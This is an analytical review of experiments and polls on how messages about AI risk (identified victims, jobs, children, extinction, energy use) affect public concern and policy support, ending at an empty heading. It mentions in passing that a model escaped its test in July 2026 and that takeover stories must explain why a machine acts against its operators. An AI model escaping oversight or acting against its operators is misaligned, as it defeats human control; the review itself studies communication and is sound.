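Suppose that half of all readers are easily moved, and rate any story as both more vivid and more worrying than other readers do. Vividness and concern will then be correlated even if vividness has no effect on concern. If one-victim stories also get higher vividness ratings, the analysis will report an indirect effect that does not exist. Concern could also make a story seem more vivid. Measuring concern beforehand helps account for differences in how worried people already were, but not in how they respond to stories.

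Estimates of why a story changes support can be misleading. In the As-If Machine experiment on science funding, Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that co-writing a personal story, compared with writing about an unrelated subject, raised policy support by 0.33 standard deviations by making the issue feel closer. Yet the total effect was only 0.10, and not significantly different from zero. If both estimates are right, the story also lowered support by 0.23 in some other way. It seems at least as likely that people who already favoured science funding said the subject felt close to them, which would inflate the 0.33 estimate.

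Ashkinaze and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation, because they did not randomise closeness. They also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would need to be to erase the indirect effect. In the science experiment, it would have to create a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and policy attitudes that the model leaves unexplained. For satellite cybersecurity, the figures were 0.56 and 0.62, so a hidden cause would have to be stronger to erase the effect there.

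*Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* describes a similar sequence in charitable giving, in which an identified victim evokes a mental image, which leads to sympathy and then a donation. This makes Ward's explanation more plausible, but the paper relies on the same kind of analysis. A better test is to vary the vividness directly. Jenni and Loewenstein did this with small samples and found no effect. A study of Facebook advertisements about COVID-19, with a sample of 221,829, found that those placing the risk in a specific scenario drew the most clicks. In a follow-up with 4,233 people, specific messages again raised interest in learning about the risk, while emotional tone and personal relevance did not. Specific detail can evidently attract attention, but clicking on an advertisement is very different from worrying about a danger or supporting a law.

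### A victim of something that has not happened

Most of Ward's stories came from news reports, but the team made up the most compelling one. It was about one person harmed in a future attack with a nerve agent that AI had designed.

The story had an identified victim and a mechanism but no precedent, and it still did better than stories about real events. Writers can apparently make a threat concrete even if it has never happened, which matters for people who warn about extinction, because they have no past case to point to.

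The comparison can't rule out that being hypothetical made the nerve agent story less compelling, though. A nerve agent attack is more severe than a deepfake or a wrongful match by facial-recognition software, and that alone could have put the story ahead. A real attack might have been even more compelling. The ranking is also less certain than the overall comparison, because only a fraction of the 1,794 participants read each story. With four topics and equal groups, that would be about 220 people per story.

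Ashkinaze and colleagues provide better evidence that an invented future can feel close. Co-writing a personal story about the future raised how close people felt to the issue by 0.80 standard deviations for science funding and 0.90 for satellites, compared with writing about something unrelated. The main effect of the stories was generally to reduce the number of people who felt that the issue had very little to do with their own lives.

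Neither experiment tested a story about extinction. Ward's team considered extinction a particular challenge because it would have billions of victims, none of whom are victims yet. A writer could still follow one person through the catastrophe, but a story about loss of control also has to explain why a machine would act against its operators, and focusing on one victim doesn't help with that. A story about a chemical weapon needs less explanation, since readers already know what the weapon does and can imagine a person using one. A reader who commented on the results doubted that they applied to extinction at all, because very specific scenarios of an AI takeover seem to backfire.

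### Concern as a target

Ward's team measured concern but not policy support, and other research on individual victims suggests that the two may not rise together. Hart and colleagues review work by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, who found that Americans supported welfare *less* after a story about one poor person than after statistics about poverty. In another experiment, people who read about the danger to many polar bears supported climate policies more than people who read about the danger to one. A possible reason is that people blame individuals for their own misfortune. Readers of a story about a teenager and a chatbot could likewise blame the parents instead of the company.

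Emotion doesn't reliably lead to donations either. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, pictures and descriptions of a child produced stronger emotions without making people more willing to donate. In one, a personal letter from the parents of a child who had died of cancer moved people more than a description of a hospital's work, but made them less willing to give. Some AI laws have followed reports about named children, but when campaigners asked people to rank several messages, a vivid one did badly.

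Another commenter objected to treating concern as a goal in itself. Ward's team had criticised a thought experiment about asking an AI to copy a strawberry down to its cells, because readers might struggle to see the danger. They preferred an argument that AI systems able to do human work could earn money, rent more hardware and multiply into the billions. The commenter replied that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to frighten anyone. The commenter accepted vivid writing if it is accurate and gives people the right intuitions, but thought that more concern is a good sign only if people have understood something true.

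In their reply, the team accepted the point about the strawberry and agreed that their outcome was imprecise. They could hardly have used their data to defend the preferred argument, which has no identified victim and which they did not test.

The objection is strongest for the nerve agent story. Readers of a news story can at least check that the harm happened. Readers of an invented attack may learn that AI could help someone design a chemical weapon, but not how likely that is, and because of the availability heuristic, a memorable example will probably make it seem more likely anyway. Researchers could test for this by asking readers afterwards to estimate something with a known answer, such as how often facial-recognition software misidentifies people, and comparing which version of the story leads to more accurate estimates.

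## Jobs and children ranked against extinction: message tests by campaigners

Campaigners often have to choose a topic before they choose how much detail to give, so they test messages on many topics against one another. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to choose among 18 short messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The researchers conclude that people are mobilised by whatever "feels concrete and immediate in their lives". The ranking is believable, but their results suggest that concreteness is not the main reason for it.

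The paper is a joint project of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to put pressure on politicians over AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They had a strategy to promote, in which campaigners start with everyday harms and then turn the public pressure into rules that also guard against catastrophe. Three months before the test, the Seismic Foundation's chief executive predicted in the foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* that public concern about AI was "about to break into the mainstream". A communications professional who welcomed the result still described it, in *Messages, frames and messengers*, as "a single research report arguing for one mobilisation strategy".

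### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

The survey ran online on 20 and 21 October 2025. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling.

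This method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose. When researchers ask for ratings out of ten instead, some people give nearly everything an eight.

Each person saw 15 × 4 = 60 messages, counting repeats. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person, or some 3,540 times in the whole survey. The simplest way to score a message is

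score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown.

If people picked a message as best 1,100 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be

(1,100 − 700) / 3,540 ≈ 0.11.

Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the 18 messages' scores average about zero. A message that scores zero is as compelling as the average message in the set, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are compelling.

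With 1,063 people, the ranking of the whole sample should be fairly reliable. Even if each person gives the same verdict on a message every time it appears, the 95% margin of error on its score is only about

1.96 × √(0.5 / 1,063) ≈ 0.04,

before weighting. (The 0.5 is the variance of a single verdict if people pick at random.) Subgroups are a different matter. A representative sample of this size includes roughly 120 people aged 18 to 24, and for them the same margin is about 0.13.

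### The ranking

Jobs was the highest-scoring theme, followed by children. The three messages about children scored about the same, so that theme's result did not depend on the wording of a single message. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People tended to pick the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

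The order varied somewhat between groups:

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Existential risk came fourth of six |
| Aged 25–34 | Most receptive to inequality |
| Aged 35–44 | More receptive to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over, especially with adult children | Strongest response to jobs and children |
| Women | Stronger response to children than men |
| People without children | Children came second |
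| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Most receptive to weapons of mass destruction |

In Trippenbach and colleagues' results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among the youngest adults. These results don't support their abstract, which calls it "the lowest-performing theme across all demographics". The fourth place could be due to chance, because few young adults took part, but so could some of the last places in other small groups.

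The stronger version has spread anyway. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk is "last on the public's list of AI concerns across every demographic". That also treats a ranking of messages as a ranking of concerns, but someone can be very worried about extinction and still find three particular sentences about it unconvincing.

### Does concreteness explain the order?

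Four of the six themes concern present harms: jobs, children, inequality and mental health. Jobs and children ranked above weapons of mass destruction, but inequality and mental health did not, so people did not simply prefer whatever is close to their own lives.

Weapons of mass destruction are a useful test because the harm is among the most severe short of extinction and the mechanism needs little explanation. That theme beat existential risk, which fits the idea that a clear mechanism helps. But it lost to jobs, where the mechanism is no clearer and much of the harm is still a forecast. In Ward's experiment, a fictional nerve agent attack was the most compelling story, so the topic may do better when a writer has room to include a victim and a plot.

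The most vivid message that the researchers describe did badly. Its speaker had found AI "a good therapist" until it made them doubt "what's even real anymore". Without this message, the average score for the mental health theme would have been about zero instead of negative. The result doesn't show that personal stories don't work, because the message also starts by praising AI, its speaker is anonymous, and a reader may not understand what happened.

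The researchers also varied their tactics. Some messages stated a risk, while others appealed to consensus or told a story. Stating a risk worked best for jobs and children, but each theme had only three messages, so a tactic's result within a theme depends on one or two sentences. Overall, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the tactic. Although the paper has "concrete" in its title, they report no comparison between a vague and a detailed message on the same theme, so their results don't separate the effect of detail from the effect of theme.

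A simpler explanation is that people picked the issues they already cared about. The researchers partly accept this. They write that themes "rooted in currently salient concerns" did best, and they think inflation and the cost of living helped the jobs messages. If so, the ranking reflects American politics in October 2025 at least as much as how to describe a danger.

The ranking also covers only six themes, none of which included political chaos. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that the paper cites, 77% of Americans worried that people could use AI to stir up political chaos, more than the 71% who were concerned that it would permanently put too many people out of work.

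The short format may also have put extinction at a greater disadvantage than the other topics. The messages were all about the same length, and the one about the therapist is a single short sentence. A sentence of that length is enough to warn that a chatbot might harm a child, but not to explain loss of control.

### Three psychological explanations

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people. They acknowledge that they inferred these from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

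The first is that people avoid thinking about death. This draws on terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s. They proposed that people hold on to their self-esteem and their culture's beliefs to protect themselves from the terror that awareness of death would otherwise cause. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something else. According to the theory, those who wrote about death should then defend their worldview more strongly.

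This effect has not replicated well. For the Many Labs 4 project, researchers at many laboratories repeated a 1994 experiment with more than 1,500 people in total. In the original, Americans who wrote about their own death then showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. The replication found no such effect, with or without guidance from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory dispute the project's data analysis.

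Even if the theory is right, it doesn't fit the ranking very well. Weapons of mass destruction should remind people of death about as much as extinction does. The children theme is also linked to death, since focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots. And some people might defend their worldview by demanding strict laws rather than by ignoring the threat.

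The second explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate repeated doubling. A quantity that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger after ten years, and most people guess far less. Someone with this bias may think superhuman AI is far off. But large-scale job losses also depend on how quickly AI improves, so the bias should make them seem far off too, and it doesn't easily explain why jobs ranked first.

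The third is that extinction gives people no personal point of reference. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, but remembering a message is different from acting on it. The group results also count against this idea. Messages about jobs and children did best among people aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, and people without children ranked the children theme second, so both groups seem to have been thinking of others.

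Other explanations seem at least as plausible. Rethink Priorities found that many people don't believe AI could cause extinction. Others may believe it but see no point in signing a petition, much as viewers of *The Day After* lost some of their faith in political action. MaxDiff records which message people picked, not why, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What people searched for

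Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how popular a search is over time, to compare worldwide interest in three phrases between August 2021 and September 2025.

Searches for "AI extinction" started from a very low base and peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose with news of particular deaths: a Belgian man in April 2023, Setzer in October 2024 and Raine in August 2025. The last peak was large and sudden. Searches for "AI extinction" rose slightly at the same time, which the researchers attribute to the same news rather than to growing interest in extinction. They say AI safety events never produced a rise in interest in "AI regulation" anywhere near the scale of the interest in AI suicide.

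This is decent evidence that a named person's death attracts attention. However, people looking for news about a death have an obvious phrase to search for, while someone worried about AI killing everyone could search for many things other than "AI extinction". The data also can't separate the effect of a victim from that of news coverage. The highest peak for "AI extinction" came from a sentence that mentioned no victim or mechanism, presumably because famous people had signed it and newspapers reported it. The researchers describe search data as volatile and a limited guide to lasting interest.

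### From everyday worries to catastrophic risks

The proposed strategy depends on spillover, meaning that laws people demand because of one harm also protect them against others. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots. Anger over these could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They concede that it could just as well lead only to parental controls.

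Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator whom Transformer interviewed, has roughly this fear. He thinks that a popular movement would eventually drop extinction from its demands, and that bans on data centres or laws on child safety aren't necessarily good policy. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. Participants in the message test did not choose between laws, so the test has no bearing on this disagreement.

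The researchers also recommend two audiences, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians". To find them, they asked people in five countries to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. A clustering algorithm then sorted respondents into 20 groups, and the researchers singled out those that were more civically active and either more concerned about AI or more exposed to it at work. These people may well be easier to mobilise. But the researchers picked them partly because they were already worried and active, so their worry and activity aren't evidence that a message about jobs would move them.

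### Compelling is not the same as persuasive

The researchers in the Seismic test wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to contact a representative or sign a petition. They had participants judge the messages, but did not measure participants' opinions before and after or ask them to sign anything. This is a limitation because people are not very good at predicting what will persuade them.

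In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed about 150 pairs of messages to see whether the message people judged more persuasive was also the one that changed more minds. It was about 58% of the time, little better than chance. MaxDiff may do better than the ratings most of those studies used, but it still relies on people's own judgement of a message.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme ranked highest, but it may therefore lead to less political action than its score suggests. Randomised experiments on job-loss messages are a better guide to whether they lead to political action.

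A message that ranks last may still raise support. Suppose messages on the six themes would raise support for an AI law by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 points compared with no message. The weakest would come last in a MaxDiff test, yet its 3-point gain would match the best result for policy support in the 63-country climate experiment. The ranking would be the same if the gains were 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. Without a group that reads no message, the researchers cannot tell these cases apart.

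Other experiments suggest that messages about extinction have some effect. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Wilson's small, uncontrolled pilot, 56% of those who read an explanation of superintelligence said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The Seismic ranking also predates July 2026, when a model escaped its test. That incident made catastrophe seem more plausible to the focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

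### Blue Rose Research's tests

Blue Rose Research, a polling firm run by David Shor that works with Democrats, runs experiments inside online surveys to estimate how far each message moves people towards a candidate or party. Its slide deck *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In, gives the effects of seven messages about AI. The messages were meant for campaigns for governor, so "support" in the deck presumably means support for a Democratic candidate.

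| Message | Gain in support (points) | Percentile among messages tested |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make high-stakes decisions | 1.9 | 95th |
| Safeguards against AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 | 92nd |
| Consent and payment for artists | 1.3 | 69th |
| Children's safety | 1.3 | 68th |
| Data centres raise bills, and Trump and tech billionaires are to blame | 0.6 | 30th |
| A Democratic governor opposes data centres that shift costs onto communities | 0.6 | 28th |
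| AI for early warnings of extreme weather | 0.4 | 20th |

The deck also shows that the concern people rank highest may not make the most effective message. Blue Rose Research showed people random pairs of complaints about data centres and asked which was more concerning. People chose higher utility bills 64% of the time, more often than any other complaint, yet the two messages about the costs of data centres were among the weaker ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because people ranked the complaints only against one another and the messages contained other material, but a campaign that relied on the ranking alone would probably have led with bills.

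Blue Rose Research explains that its less effective messages were about abstract ideas such as fairness and corruption, but this is hard to reconcile with the messages themselves. One of the less effective messages was about electricity bills, a very concrete issue, while the winning message is a general principle about human judgement. Blaming someone didn't help much here either, although *Democrats Don’t Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* reports that Blue Rose Research has generally found messages with a villain the most effective.

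The best and worst messages are only 1.5 points apart, and the deck gives no sample sizes or margins of error for them. A simple comparison of yes-or-no answers would need about 8,500 people per message to have a margin of error of 1.5 points. Pollsters can manage with far fewer if they know how people voted before, but the exact order is still not very reliable.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* is a broader slide deck that draws on surveys of about 2,700 to 8,600 people each, conducted from December 2025 to March 2026. It links AI to people's anger about the cost of living. In these surveys, 79% of respondents were concerned that the government has no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, and 58% would put help for those workers ahead of incentives for technology companies.

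In March, 56% of those surveyed were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about losing a job in the next year for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high, because it includes jobs lost to AI. The gap is small, but it resembles the conjunction fallacy, in that naming a concrete cause seems to have made the same event more worrying.

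People were concerned about AI, but it was not a top issue for them. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other over the previous year. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that even in April 2026, hardly anyone mentioned AI when a Fox News poll asked people to name their most important issue in their own words.

The deck ends with a comparison of more than 1,000 political videos that Blue Rose Research had tested since January 2025. Videos that combined AI with economic populism raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. In the example script, AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The script accuses large corporations of planning to keep the profits, then promises a guaranteed job, health care and housing, which corporations and billionaires would pay for. Even if this script did very well,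 nobody could tell whether the job-loss figure, the accusation or the promises caused the effect. And because the test measured support for Democrats, it doesn't show that such a video would increase support for a particular AI law. The video might even make Republicans less willing to back one.

### A persuasive claim can be false

In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) accuses Blue Rose Research of passing off a Democratic messaging document as a study of public opinion. ITIF is a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, and large technology companies help fund it. The paper ends by recommending ITIF's own programme for helping displaced workers. Blue Rose Research does not appear to have replied.

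Some of the criticism is fair, because the question behind the 58% figure made people choose between helping workers, "even if" this limits profits, and helping companies, "even if" this lets them profit while eliminating American jobs. Someone who thinks that a growing technology industry is good for workers had no answer that matched their view. Most people would probably want to help displaced workers however a pollster worded the question, but the 58% doesn't measure how many would accept slower innovation in return.

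Other parts of ITIF's criticism are weaker. ITIF claims the poll primed people with talk of a rigged economy, but the phrases it quotes come from the deck's summary, not from a survey question. Blue Rose Research did ask whether America is "rigged for the elite", but it offered "mostly fair for everyone" as the alternative and asked the question in December, three months before the questions about AI and workers. ITIF also complains that the deck buries a balanced result, 44% optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, and leads with the 69% who expect AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful. The same slide shows both results, along with one that ITIF leaves out, in which only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic.

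ITIF's strongest objection is to the 75% figure. The script gives no source for it, and economists have no agreed forecast that it could come from. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, writes that AI could hollow out jobs, reshape them gradually, create new ones, or do all three. Horwitz and Moller (2026), in *AI Disruption Plan*, call AI's effect on American jobs unclear, and they write for Third Way, a centre-left think tank with no obvious reason to help the technology industry. Some forecasts do involve hundreds of millions of jobs, but these are jobs "exposed to automation", which may change without disappearing. Enormous losses are possible, but viewers will take "is projected" to mean that experts expect them.

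Blue Rose Research could correctly measure that a video wins votes even if the video contains a false figure. Similarly, the low rank of extinction messages is not evidence that the risk of extinction is low. But a firm that tests 1,000 videos and keeps the ones that win the most votes will keep exaggerations whenever they help, unless somebody checks the facts separately. News coverage may not catch these exaggerations. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* covered the survey results at length without mentioning the videos or the 75% figure.

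ITIF could check the video's claim because it gave a specific figure, 75%, instead of warning about "many jobs." Blue Rose Research could measure the figure's effect by testing the same video with a vaguer claim or a sourced estimate, but its deck includes no such comparison.

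## Job loss and energy use: experiments on policy support and petitions

The people who ranked messages for the Seismic Foundation found warnings about jobs the most compelling, but they were not asked to act on them. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, showed most of them a politician's speech about AI and jobs, and then offered them real Change.org petitions to sign. A speech that warned of job losses made people more likely to want politicians to intervene, but not noticeably more willing to sign.

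### Three speeches about jobs

The team wrote three short speeches for a fictitious politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse conditions, and promised policies to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised some policies of each kind. A control group read no speech. The team preregistered the experiment and ran it in October and early November 2024.

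Afterwards, people said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave two reasons, and ticked any policies they favoured from a list of nine. They could then choose one of three petitions, each matching one of the three speeches, or choose none. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with no speech.

| Outcome | Control group | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
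|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a reason | | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech is about a familiar harm, but it isn't very concrete: it has no numbers, dates or named workers, only "certain occupations" that will become outdated. A fairly vague warning can evidently raise demand for government action if people already understand the danger. Before reading anything, about two-thirds of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. After the speech, more people gave job losses as a reason, but the increase was mostly among those who had started out optimistic.

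Each speech also came with a remedy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the warning. Someone who has just read a politician's promise to act may simply agree that politicians should act. That can't be the whole explanation, because the optimistic speech promised government action too and seems to have lowered demand for it. (The drop is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.033 after statistical adjustments and 0.095 without them.)

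Whether the speech was optimistic or pessimistic mattered less when people chose specific policies. All three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, education and limits on large technology companies. Among the 10,877 people who said they had paid attention, support for those limits rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech and by 2.4 after the optimistic one. The effects were probably similar because both speeches got people thinking about the subject. The exception was a tax on firms that use robots, which had clearly more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one.

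None of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology. A more concrete approach might change this. Battiston and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and others, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution. However, the videos also gave a demonstration, while the speeches only made claims, so workers may have responded to the proof rather than the concrete detail.

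About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences in policy views between the groups. With roughly 750 people per group, the margin of error on demand for intervention is about 5 points, so the team could have missed a smaller lasting effect. The result still suggests that the full effect of one speech doesn't last long, at least when a US election and the fall of the German government happen in between.

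### Willing to sign, and signing

Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. That is 320 people, or one in 15 of those who had said they would.

Part of this gap comes from the design. Midway through the survey, people said which petition they would sign, but the polling company allowed a link to Change.org only on the last page. By then they had been answering questions for about 15 minutes, and signing meant going to another website and supporting a cause in public. A campaign that asked people to sign as soon as they felt moved might lose fewer of them. Even so, a researcher relying on the first question alone would have greatly overestimated how many people were ready to act.

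The people who actually signed also chose differently. In the control group, the pessimistic petition was slightly more popular than the balanced one (17% to 16%). But the balanced petition received 52% of the actual signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. People may prefer to take a moderate position when others can see it.

Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures on Change.org to the speeches, so the experiment shows how a speech affects willingness to sign, not whether people actually sign. Matching them might not have helped much. If 3% of people sign in one group, an experiment with about 3,000 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if at least about 4.4% sign in the other, which is nearly 50% more signatures. An experiment that measures real action therefore needs an easier action or far more participants.

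Only the optimistic and balanced speeches reduced willingness to sign a petition, although the paper's subtitle says that politicising AI in general "reduces mobilization potential". The pessimistic speech left willingness roughly unchanged, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. It could have raised willingness by 3 points at most, about half the increase it produced in demand for intervention.

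The speech groups are also hard to compare with the control group. Everyone who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and some people gave up at that point. The control group had no such questions. Those who stayed in the speech groups were therefore probably more patient or attentive, and such people may be less inclined to sign petitions whatever they have read. The team reweighted the groups by age, gender, education, income and employment and got similar results, but this doesn't correct for differences in patience.

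Comparing the speeches with one another avoids the problem, since all three groups faced such questions. People who read the pessimistic speech were about 4 points more willing to sign than those who read either of the other two. So a warning seems to mobilise people better than reassurance, and its advantage over no speech may be larger than the table shows.

A similar gap between opinion and action appears in earlier work on automation. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises a 2022 experiment in which telling people how easily machines could take over jobs raised their support for redistribution but had little effect on their intentions to retrain.

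### When percentages make job loss less threatening

To make a forecast of job losses more concrete, a writer could say which industries will lose jobs, and how many. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, tested both kinds of detail in seven experiments in China, with about 1,900 participants in total. Adding the numbers made AI seem less threatening.

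In the basic version, all participants read an invented forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then read a list of the industries affected: logistics, manufacturing, education and the arts, office administration, sales, finance and other industries. Another group read the same list with a percentage for each entry. The percentages ranged from 7% to 10% and added up to 58%. Participants rated how likely unemployment caused by AI was, from 0 to 100, and how threatening they found AI, on a seven-point scale.

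Wu and colleagues found lower threat ratings with percentages in all seven experiments. These are the averages for the last six:

| Experiment | What was new | List only | List with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Also asked how familiar people were with algorithms | 4.86 | 4.27 |
| 3 | Only two entries, at 28% and 30% | 4.71 | 4.24 |
| 4 | Two entries, and a higher total (59%) in the version with percentages | 4.65 | 4.19 |
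| 5 | Measured tolerance of ambiguity | 4.60 | 4.21 |
| 6 | Measured support for AI research | 4.59 | 3.95 |
| 7 | Asked which jobs people would recommend to a friend | 4.39 | 3.93 |

The differences range from about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a change of a few words. In the fourth experiment, people who read the higher forecast still found AI less threatening.

The first experiment also had a group that read only the total. Listing the industries didn't make AI seem more threatening than giving the total alone. Support theory would predict an increase, because a list brings more possibilities to mind. But each group had only about 110 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

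The researchers attribute this to people adding when they read a list and averaging when they read percentages. Each industry in a plain list adds evidence that job losses are coming. Seven percentages between 7% and 10% average about 8%, which is much less alarming than 58%. Karmarkar and Kupor had found the same pattern with other risks and called it the unlikelihood effect. In one of their scenarios, people told that a flea bite has a 58% chance of causing an infection judge the infection less likely if they also learn how much of that chance comes from each kind of flea. According to UC San Diego's *The More Specifics People Have on Potential Dangers*, extra detail also made people think they were less likely to win something, so the effect isn't specific to fear.

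If people average the percentages, they should find two entries of about 30% much more alarming than seven entries of about 8%. But the likelihood ratings were almost identical, at 56.8 with two entries (experiment 4) and 56.4 with seven (experiment 5), which is a weakness in the averaging explanation. The groups without percentages gave average ratings of about 62 and 61. Perhaps the percentages kept people close to the total they had read, while people who saw no percentages were freer to imagine a higher risk. Or perhaps only some people average. Researchers who repeated Karmarkar and Kupor's work confirmed the effect, but concluded that it comes at least partly from a few people who have trouble understanding and combining probabilities.

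The wording could have contributed too. Wu and colleagues call the percentages probabilities, but they are shares of jobs. In the English translation, 28% of the *replaced* jobs come from services and 30% from everything else, which leaves 42% unaccounted for. If the Chinese text has the same flaw, some readers may have trusted the forecast less. The percentages also add information. Seven similar percentages suggest that the losses are spread out, while a plain list could also describe one industry losing nearly all its jobs, so the comparison is less like a pure equivalence frame than it first appears.

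The experiments show that breaking a total into numbered parts can weaken its effect. They don't show that a forecast with a number is more reassuring than one without, because both groups read a total. A warning that gives separate probabilities for several routes to an AI catastrophe could be weakened in the same way, but the experiments didn't test one.

The policy question measured support for AI research, not regulation. Support averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale with percentages and 4.68 without. People who want less research might also want stricter rules, but someone can consistently favour both generous research funding and strict rules.

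### Messages about AI's electricity use

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did ask about regulation in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. Some participants read a positive message, which said that AI could cut the energy use of buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% in combination with other policies and cleaner power. Others read a negative message, which said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and that AI as a whole could come to use as much as the Netherlands or Sweden. Half of each message's readers were told that it came from a scientist and half that it came from a news article, which made four groups. A fifth group read no message.

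The scales ran from −100 to 100. These are the effects compared with no message:

| Outcome | Positive message | Negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
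| Expected future use of chatbots | −0.6 (not significant) | −9.3 |

The negative message changed beliefs about the environment more than five times as much as it changed support for regulation. Regulation had an average rating of 42 without any message, so many people had reasons to support it that did not depend on the message. The 5.4-point gain in support is also uncertain, since a conventional 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 11 points. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which is reasonable because they had predicted the direction in advance.

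The researchers write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation, but that result wasn't significant even with the one-tailed test (p = 0.069). The positive message had a much larger effect on support for subsidies. The researchers suggest that this was because the subsidy was for the technology the message described. If so, the fit between a message and a policy may matter more than how striking the message is. The negative message was about AI's electricity use in general, and it might have increased support for a rule about data centres' power supply more than it did for "stricter environmental regulation".

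Whether the information came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. Only people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge differed significantly by source, and with so many outcomes compared, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Comparing the energy use of Google searches with Ireland's makes an unfamiliar quantity easier to grasp, but the experiment doesn't show whether this helped, because nobody read the negative message without the comparison. The comparison also describes how much energy would be used if every search used AI in a certain way, and a hurried reader may remember it as the amount AI already uses.

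Other experiments have varied the overall tone of a text. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample. It measured opinions about developing, funding and banning AI. People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The result doesn't show whether the hopeful text raised support or the ominous one lowered it. Some participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films. These vivid images made no difference, perhaps because people know that film robots are fiction.

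A preregistered German experiment with 862 people had a similar result for trust, which was higher after people read a news-style article about AI's progress than after they read one about its risks. In a second experiment, 868 people got the information from a chatbot instead, and the framing affected their opinions only indirectly, by changing how afraid they were.

These experiments compare good news with bad news, so they can't show whether bad news has more effect when it is more specific. They do show that what people have just read affects their opinions of AI, and the results from Brodeur and colleagues suggest that it affects their policy views less.

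### Opposition to data centres

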